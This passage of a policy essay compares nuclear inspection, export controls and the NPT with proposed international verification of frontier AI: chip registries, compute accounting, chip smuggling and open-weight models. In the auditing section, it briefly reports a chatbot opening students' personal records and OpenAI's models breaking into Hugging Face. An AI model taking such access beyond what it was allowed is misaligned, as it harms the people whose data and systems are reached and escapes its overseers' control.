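Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

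Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). A month later, his agency was asking for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By then, attackers had hit Iranian nuclear sites again, in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect and holds the victim responsible (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iranian state media). The four Western governments replied in effect that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents it.

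Both sides have a point, and the dispute is discouraging for any inspection agency, because inspectors are the first to suffer from it and cannot settle it. A country under threat of attack has a reason to hide what it has left, and its rivals treat the hiding as a reason for more threats.

### What an AI agency could count

An AI agency could ask for declarations of advanced chips, the data centres that house them and large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a worldwide chip registry and a chain of custody, meaning a record of who has held each chip since it left the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start such a registry. The same records would help governments that limit chip sales. Before a training run, a developer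 could declare how much compute it plans to use, and afterwards it could report how the model did on safety tests.

Chips are easy to count. They resemble the sealed fuel assemblies at a power station more than the powder at a reprocessing plant. Each can carry a serial number, and a data centre either has it or does not. Inspectors would not need to look at every one. Baker describes a method in which they pick serial numbers at random from the registry and the operator has to produce those chips. To have a probability p of noticing that M chips are missing from a registry of N, the number of chips to check is about

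log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N).

Suppose the registry lists a million chips and a forbidden project would need 10,000 of them. If those were missing, a chip picked at random from the registry would have a 99 percent chance of being in its proper place. The chance of 230 such picks all being in place is just under 10 percent. So 230 checks give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, regardless of the size of the buildings.

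Baker also worked out a much harder case, in which there are 2.5 billion chips, far more than the industry was making, and a violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. He roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year. He put the cost of interrupting data centres at about 0.006 percent of world economic output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the expense alone ruled out inspection.

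Inspectors can count chips, but to check what the chips are doing they would need to account for compute, which, like plutonium powder, has to be measured. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors could account for those operations to within 1 percent, the error could still be about 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a whole training run. A compute balance at a large site would thus run into the same difficulty as the plutonium balance at Rokkasho.

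Inspectors might get around this by examining the work itself. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, which Baker builds on, would have each chip periodically save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer keeps a record of every training run. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and asks the developer to show which declared run each one came from. A computer that both sides trust then repeats a small stretch of that run to confirm that the run, as recorded, produces those weights. The inspector can then confirm that the chip was doing declared work without seeing the data or keeping the model. Baker acknowledges that this would need new chip features and a good deal of research.

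An AI agency would also need its own equivalent of the significant quantity. At the chip speed just mentioned, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 chips three months. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, this number keeps falling, because developers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. If they halved the requirement every year, 400 chips would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This is sensible, but the panel could respond only after somebody had trained such a model.

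The trained model itself has no counterpart in nuclear accounting. Plutonium can be tracked by measuring stocks because a plant that ships out 2 kg has 2 kg less. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was. An inspector who found one copy in January and one in December would report nothing missing, even if ten more had appeared elsewhere. Seals and cameras can protect the machines, but counting the copies on site would not reveal that the weights had been copied elsewhere.

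A break in monitoring AI would therefore do more lasting damage than it has in Iran. Inspectors who return to Isfahan and find the missing uranium can weigh it and largely restore their accounts. But if they returned to a data centre after a year and found a model's weights still there, they would learn almost nothing about where any copies were. Baker also notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors wipe off walls, which have revealed several undeclared programmes.

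| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Possible AI counterpart | Where the transfer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Sites, and amounts of uranium and plutonium | Chips, data centres, large training runs | Nobody can list every copy of a model |
| Measurement | Counting, weighing, radiation detectors | Counting chips, reading their logs | A chip's presence does not reveal its work |
| Seals and cameras | On containers and in plants | On servers and in data centres | Copying removes nothing |
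| Analysis of samples | Laboratories identify particles | Repeating part of a training run, testing the model | Software leaves no particles behind |
| Report of a breach | From the board to the Security Council | The same route, or a new council | The two leading AI countries both hold a veto |

The veto matters more for AI than it has for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let it inspect some civilian plants. An AI agency would have to begin with two of those five, the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Neither has ever had to accept the full inspections that Japan and Germany have accepted for decades, and either could veto sanctions against itself.

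### Four ways of organising the checks

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. His claim covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on engineers inventing hardware checks that are secure and cheap and that protect secrets. He sets aside whether governments would want the treaty.

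His argument about secrecy is partly persuasive. Countries let the IAEA put cameras near centrifuges whose designs are secret, and American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid the warheads' shape. The IAEA reported in 1998 that no government had complained of a leak of safeguards information since 1970. But the weights of a frontier model may fit on a portable drive, so a dishonest inspector might be able to steal the model itself, which is impossible with an enrichment plant. AI companies would therefore have more reason than nuclear operators to worry about dishonest inspectors.

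Baker advises starting with an incomplete system and building in the legal power to extend it. Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at the time would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. In the 1990s, safeguards changed fastest where the agency already had the authority and needed no new ratification.

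Haydn Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency, which he wrote in September 2024, follows the same gradual approach in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes form a network, share data and agree on how to test.
3. Governments turn the results into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance. It first compares what companies publish with what they promised, then tries out remote checks on chips that do not reveal what the chips are computing.
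5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, mainly to make sure that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

The agency would also spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Belfield does not expect inspections soon, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its own model inspection agreement. The early phases have some basis, because several governments had already founded AI safety institutes when he wrote. But by mid-2025 both Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of theirs, and the American government has since rejected any new global governance structure, which the plan requires from the third phase on, if not earlier.

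Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because those allies would fear Chinese spying. Such an agency would be easier to set up but much less useful. Its members would inspect the countries they worry about least, and it could not tell an American company whether a Chinese rival had slowed down.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in 2023, modelled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's aviation regulator against common standards, rather than inspecting airliners itself, and other countries decide how to respond to a bad result. After it raised serious concerns about Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. An AI organisation like this would certify countries, while Belfield's agency would monitor companies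 and data centres directly, though he considers this a difference of degree.

Certification needs few inspectors and lets each government keep its companies' secrets from other countries. It suits industries where every country wants its regulator to be strict, such as aviation, where a lax regulator endangers its own country's passengers. In frontier AI, a government may prefer to be lenient because it hopes to win a race against other countries. Those countries would then have to trust a certificate from an official whose government wants the company to succeed. Countries created nuclear safeguards because they did not want to rely on such assurances from each other.

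Auditors could also work inside the companies, with the complete access that Dario Amodei wants for independent evaluators. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) draws on her work as an AI auditor to argue that outsiders must have access to the environments where companies test their models, as well as to the released products. A university had hired her to examine a chatbot that answered general questions about the academic calendar, and she found it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had noticed and fixed the fault, but nobody had recorded it because no rule required them to. She writes that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, teams inside the company had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew.

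Counting chips would not have revealed those warning signs, and neither would a certificate for the American regulator. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal tests might well have seen them. This arrangement is the best of the four for finding out how models behave. August wants registration of frontier models before release, fixed legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent audits. A government can order all three for companies on its own territory without waiting for a treaty.

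But an American auditor in an American company does little to reassure China. Auditors would have to come from abroad or from an international body to do that. There is a nuclear precedent. In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent about 30 monitors to live beside a missile factory in the other's country. They watched the gates around the clock and measured or X-rayed anything large enough to be a banned missile, but did not enter the factory. AI auditors would have to go inside, because a model can be sent out over a network. Few companies would now show a foreign inspector their unreleased models, so international checks will probably have to begin with chips and buildings.

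### Kozyulin's doubts

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, doubts that an IAEA for AI is likely. In October 2026 he told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but that supporters have to explain how it would be verified, and that technically it is "practically impossible". His reasons were that the most advanced work may be secret, AI has a huge number of users, it often has both civilian and military uses, it spreads quickly, and people can build it into many other systems. He added that much would depend on the Pentagon, which in his view knows how hard AI is to control.

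Some of his reasons apply equally to nuclear technology, which was also secret and dual-use, and inspectors learned to work around both problems. His points about users and spread are stronger, because they concern finished models, and nuclear accounting doesn't help there. Nobody could inspect every phone, office and drone that runs AI. Those two points are weaker objections to rules on training frontier models, because only a few companies can afford that training and it takes place in buildings that are hard to hide.

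So Kozyulin is right to be pessimistic about a comprehensive ban, but too pessimistic about a narrow agreement on the largest training runs. Perhaps his most serious point concerns the Pentagon. If armed forces train their own models in secret data centres, they will resist inspectors more than any company would, and rivals will suspect the worst about what they cannot see.

Governments sometimes ban a weapon without arranging to check compliance, as they did in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed the programme, which the convention's members had no formal means of detecting.

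## Controlling the scarce input: fissile material and AI chips

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors spend much of their effort counting both. Many countries have the explosives, electronics and competent physicists that a bomb also requires, but making fissile material takes a specialised plant. To enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in about a year, a country would need several thousand centrifuges of the type Iran first installed. Plutonium requires a reactor and a second plant where people can handle intensely radioactive fuel from behind thick shielding.

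Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and General Groves's secret purchases of the best ore did not keep the Soviet Union from a bomb for long. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel is harder, so governments that want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading also restrict the sale of equipment for either process.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and A. Q. Khan

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the following year to agree on terms for nuclear sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of those meetings and now has 48 member governments.

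Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sell equipment designed for nuclear work, such as reactors and centrifuges, only to buyers that accept IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain vacuum pumps, high-strength steels and precision machine tools. Each government decides on export licences under its own law. When one refuses a sale because the goods might go into a weapons programme, it notifies the others so that the buyer cannot simply order from another member. The group makes decisions by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

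Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round such controls for almost thirty years. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good idea of which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan then ordered parts and materials instead of whole centrifuges, often from European companies whose governments did not yet restrict these exports, and used front companies to hide the buyer. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia, a country outside the suppliers' group, made parts for the network, and traders in Dubai passed them on. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

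Buyers can clearly get around controls on equipment, but the controls still slow them down. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the late 1980s, more than ten years after Khan came home. Libya spent years and a great deal of money without getting a working enrichment plant.

### The case for chips

In AI, the closest thing to an enrichment plant is a large collection of advanced chips. Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because fewer companies can make them. Each dual-use good on the suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, by a count he cites, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the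 world's leading chips, largely to designs by the American company Nvidia. A buyer turned down by one pump maker can try a dozen others, as Khan did, but a buyer turned down by ASML has no other source for its most advanced machines.

The key companies in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run a control system without restricting ordinary electronics. Belfield and others estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

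Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile. Enriched uranium lasts practically forever, so a country that evades the controls once can keep its bomb. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Controls on chips can therefore still have an effect even if governments start them late.

### The case that AI has no such input

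Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in their AI Frontiers essay, describing nuclear non-proliferation as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips do not meet this condition, for four reasons. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can learn to make their own chips, and export controls give them a strong commercial reason to do so. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. And a trained model is software, which developers often want to spread as widely as possible to make money.

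These four objections are not equally strong. Smuggling alone is weak evidence that controls fail, since nuclear export controls slowed Khan's customers down even though his network smuggled goods to them. The amount that gets through matters, and a smuggler of AI chips has to move far more than a smuggler of uranium. Chinese substitution is a more serious problem because chip controls lack the cooperation between rival powers that nuclear controls had. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb and both already had all the enrichment plants they needed. With chip controls, the United States is trying to hold back China, which has the money and engineers to build a rival industry.

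The last two objections have no good nuclear counterpart. A better centrifuge saves time and electricity but does not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Khan's drawings could be copied as easily as any file, but they were only instructions for plants that his customers still had to build and run, whereas model weights are the finished product.

### How many chips a model needs

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which in 2024 was about the limit of what anyone had tried. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs

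0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 29,000 chips. At eight chips and 130 kg per server, the servers holding them weigh around 470 tonnes. The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

The 25 kg stays roughly fixed, while the number of chips needed falls as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. An eight-month halving time makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

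| Compute needed halves every | Chips now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 29,000 | 16,000 | 8,800 | 4,900 |
| 8 months | 29,000 | 10,200 | 3,600 | 1,300 |
| 5 months | 29,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 | 200 |

On the central estimate, a project that needs a very large data centre today could run in a modest one three years from now. The table assumes the same chip throughout, so faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

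The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It uses models released up to 2023, and progress may have sped up now that AI systems do some of the research. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains appear only in very large training runs. If so, a small developer with a few hundred chips would benefit less than the table suggests.

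Better algorithms also help the leading companies, which use the compute they save to train stronger models. Belfield cites a projection that a single training run could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100s. Almost nobody could smuggle that many. Chip controls may therefore keep a country well behind the frontier for a long time, but they can keep it from a particular capability only until it can get enough chips to reach that capability with better algorithms.

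### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times afterwards. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

Trump then loosened the restrictions on China itself. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS would now judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. The US government approved ten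 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

The Chinese government then restricted the imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing approved them. Linked together and running at 40 percent utilization, all of those chips could finish the 10²⁶ run in under five days. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in its latest quarter. It also said it was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason.

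Beijing's decision suggests that it believes it can close the gap in chips and is willing to accept less computing power in the meantime. A country secretly seeking a bomb would not leave enriched uranium in a warehouse to encourage its own industry.

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a new American rule took effect that deals with renting chips instead of buying them. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without anyone moving them across the Chinese border. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main changes:

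- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.
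- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including the category it created for model weights.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers has 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 such chips. With 750 chips, the 10²⁶ run would take more than ten years. But if the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, 750 chips could train an equally good model in 100 days by about the middle of 2030. BIS would have to lower the limit long before then to maintain the same protection.

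### Smuggling

*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the best-documented smuggling case, a network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. The network moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which is less than a fifth of what the 10²⁶ run needs today but more than the 3,600 it would need in two years under the central estimate.

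The network used some of the same methods as Khan's, and other suspected cases are much larger. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. The American commerce secretary judged that chips sent to the five newly listed countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere. One of the five is Malaysia, where Khan's network had its factory.

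Smuggled chips have to be kept running in large numbers, which takes spare parts and electricity, so they are easier to trace than a few kilograms of fissile material. Belfield wants manufacturers to build in features that verify a chip's location, so that a chip sold to Singapore could not run unnoticed in Shenzhen. This would help only with new chips, not with the millions already sold.

### Chinese chips

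Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is still far behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of a current Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total output of computing power will be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which was released in 2022.

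The longer Epoch AI report behind that summary finds that memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor to keep it supplied with data, and Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei avoided this shortage in 2025 by using memory from South Korea and processors from TSMC, much of which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

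Export controls explain much of this, because they also cover the machines that make chips. China cannot buy ASML's best lithography equipment and probably won't have its own before 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. This evidence supports Belfield's view over that of Horowitz and Kahn, who expected Chinese companies to catch up "in time" but did not say when. For the rest of this decade, the most advanced chips look about as easy to keep from other countries as centrifuges were in the 1970s.

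However, even a small share of such a large industry is a lot of chips. Huawei's output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, enough in theory for thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Huawei designed about half of those chips mainly for running models, and its software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even if only half of the computing power were suitable for training, it would be enough for fifteen runs. Chip controls therefore cannot keep China as a whole from training a model of that size, but they limit how many Chinese developers can do so, how far beyond that size they can go and how many customers they can serve.

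Controls probably limit running models less than training them. When a chip runs a model, it often spends more time fetching the weights from memory than calculating. Epoch finds that a buyer might get the same memory speed per dollar from Huawei as from Nvidia, assuming a price of $20,000 for the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the fastest memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300.

### Downloadable models

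Anyone can download a strong AI model instead of training one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for free, and many of the best ones are Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 immediately ranked third in the world on an index of AI ability, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

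Researchers who have compared open-weight models with the best closed ones disagree somewhat about the gap, partly because they test different skills.

| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 |
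| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index and covers models released since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the longer gap for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British result. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and the test's questions may end up in the training data, so the results on private questions probably reflect real ability better. A gap of six to ten months seems more realistic than four.

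Running a downloaded model still takes chips. At two bytes per weight, Kimi-K3 is 5.6 terabytes, and holding it in fast memory takes about 40 H200s. Compressing the model reduces that number, but a criminal group still could not run thousands of copies on stolen laptops. Smaller models need less hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that people now run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing, and that by 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. The cost of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

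*The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites DeepSeek R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 despite the export controls. The company said that R1 rivalled the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. R1 is good evidence that clever engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, since DeepSeek might have trained a better model with more chips.

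### How much time chip controls buy

Chinese models are closer behind their rivals than a shortage of compute alone would predict. The compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, so a developer with one twenty-fifth of a rival's computing power would take about three years to match the rival's current model. The best open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are less than a year behind.

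There are several likely reasons. Chinese developers have Nvidia chips that they bought, rented or smuggled, as well as Huawei's chips. They can also learn from published research and from the models American companies release. American companies use a large part of their computing power to serve customers, so their advantage in training is smaller than the chip production figures suggest.

Export controls don't account for the whole gap either. American companies were already ahead in 2022 and might have stayed ahead without them. Nobody can measure what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips, so the gap of six to ten months is better evidence of how long a lead lasts than of how much time the controls added. The controls have probably added months to the lead in model quality. They have more effect on quantity, because China will have much less computing power than the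 United States for several years, which limits how many AI agents it can run as well as how many models it can train.

How long chip controls delay small states and criminal groups depends mostly on whether developers publish their weights. If the weights stayed secret, a group with 750 chips would need about three and a half years before it could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model, and many groups could not get even 750. But at present a Chinese or American company publishes a comparable model within a year, and the group can download it the same day. Chip controls alone therefore cannot delay these users as long as nuclear export controls delayed Libya.

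Horowitz and Kahn want governments to decide how to use the "window of time" that export controls create. The phrase fairly describes chip controls in late 2026, but the window is short. If a law's measures took effect 18 months after it passed, models as capable as those its drafters had studied would already be free to download.

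## The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an equivalent for AI

The NPT is a trade, whereas export controls deny countries something and offer them nothing in return. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In exchange, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five countries with the bomb would negotiate towards giving it up. By the count in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), 191 states have joined, including North Korea, which says it has left. Several people have proposed a similar trade for AI, usually one that offers countries advanced chips or access to models.

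### What each side promised

Seven of the treaty's eleven articles contain the bargain. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

- Article I: The nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them.
- Article II: All other members will not make or receive nuclear weapons.
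- Article III: Those members accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. No member may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.
- Article IV: Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others with it will do so.
- Article V: The nuclear-weapon states will share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours.
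- Article VI: All members will negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.
- Article X: A member may leave at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty's obligations are much more precise for countries without nuclear weapons than for the nuclear powers. A country without nuclear weapons has to start negotiating its inspection agreement by a set date and bring it into force within 18 months. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to reach an agreement.

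Article IX defines the nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state only if members amended the treaty, and any of the five could block that. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have trouble drawing such a line, because AI has no event like a first nuclear test that shows when a country has joined the leaders.

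Members agreed in 1968 that the treaty would initially last only 25 years, partly because Italy, West Germany and others did not want to renounce the bomb forever. In May 1995 they made the treaty permanent. The countries without nuclear weapons gave up the threat to let it lapse, which had been their best means of pressing the five members that had them.

Only North Korea has used the right to leave the treaty. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it gave notice on 12 March 1993, citing American and South Korean military exercises, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. It suspended the withdrawal that June with one day of the notice period left. In January 2003 it announced that only that day remained and that it was leaving at once. Other members have never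 agreed on whether this was valid, but the disagreement made little practical difference because North Korea kept its reactor and its plutonium.

The same clause in an AI treaty would give even less protection. A country with 29,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations about 100 days after leaving. If it already had the weights of a powerful model, it would not need to train a new one.

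### Atoms for Peace and India's test

Article IV turned a fifteen-year-old policy into a treaty obligation. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. He hoped the donations would also leave less material for bombs. The IAEA never took on much of this role. Instead the United States mostly dealt with other countries directly, and over the next two decades it helped dozens of them with research reactors, fuel or training. One American-supplied reactor, which ran on highly enriched uranium, started up in Tehran in 1967. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to 20 percent to refuel that reactor.

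The strongest evidence that Atoms for Peace spread weapons know-how comes from India. Canada supplied a research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water that slowed its neutrons. American laboratories trained hundreds of Indian scientists. Indian engineers then built a plant near Bombay that extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel by a method the Americans had developed and declassified. India had promised Canada to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the two governments had not arranged inspections. India used the plutonium in its 1974 test, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description sounded less absurd then than it does now, because both superpowers had tested nuclear explosives for civil engineering and Article V of the treaty treated such explosions as a legitimate benefit.

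India might have built a bomb without help, though probably later. It had able physicists and a strong motive, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear help generally leads to weapons programmes. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argued that nuclear power programmes also attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both may be right, because Fuhrmann counted all kinds of civilian help, while Miller looked at power stations.

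India never joined the NPT, so its nuclear test is a better argument against sharing nuclear technology without inspection than against the treaty. Article III would have required Canada to insist on safeguards for the plutonium from the reactor it supplied.

### How much the treaty achieved

The world never reached the 15 to 25 nuclear powers that Kennedy warned of in March 1963. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries acquired the bomb in the 22 years from 1945 to 1967, including Israel, which probably had one by the end of that period. Only four, including South Africa, have acquired it in the 59 years since. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the NPT's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards.

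The treaty is not the only reason that few countries have nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries could have built a bomb but had less need for one because the United States had promised to protect them. When an ally tried anyway, American pressure did more than the treaty to stop it. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but still worked towards a weapon, and the United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988.

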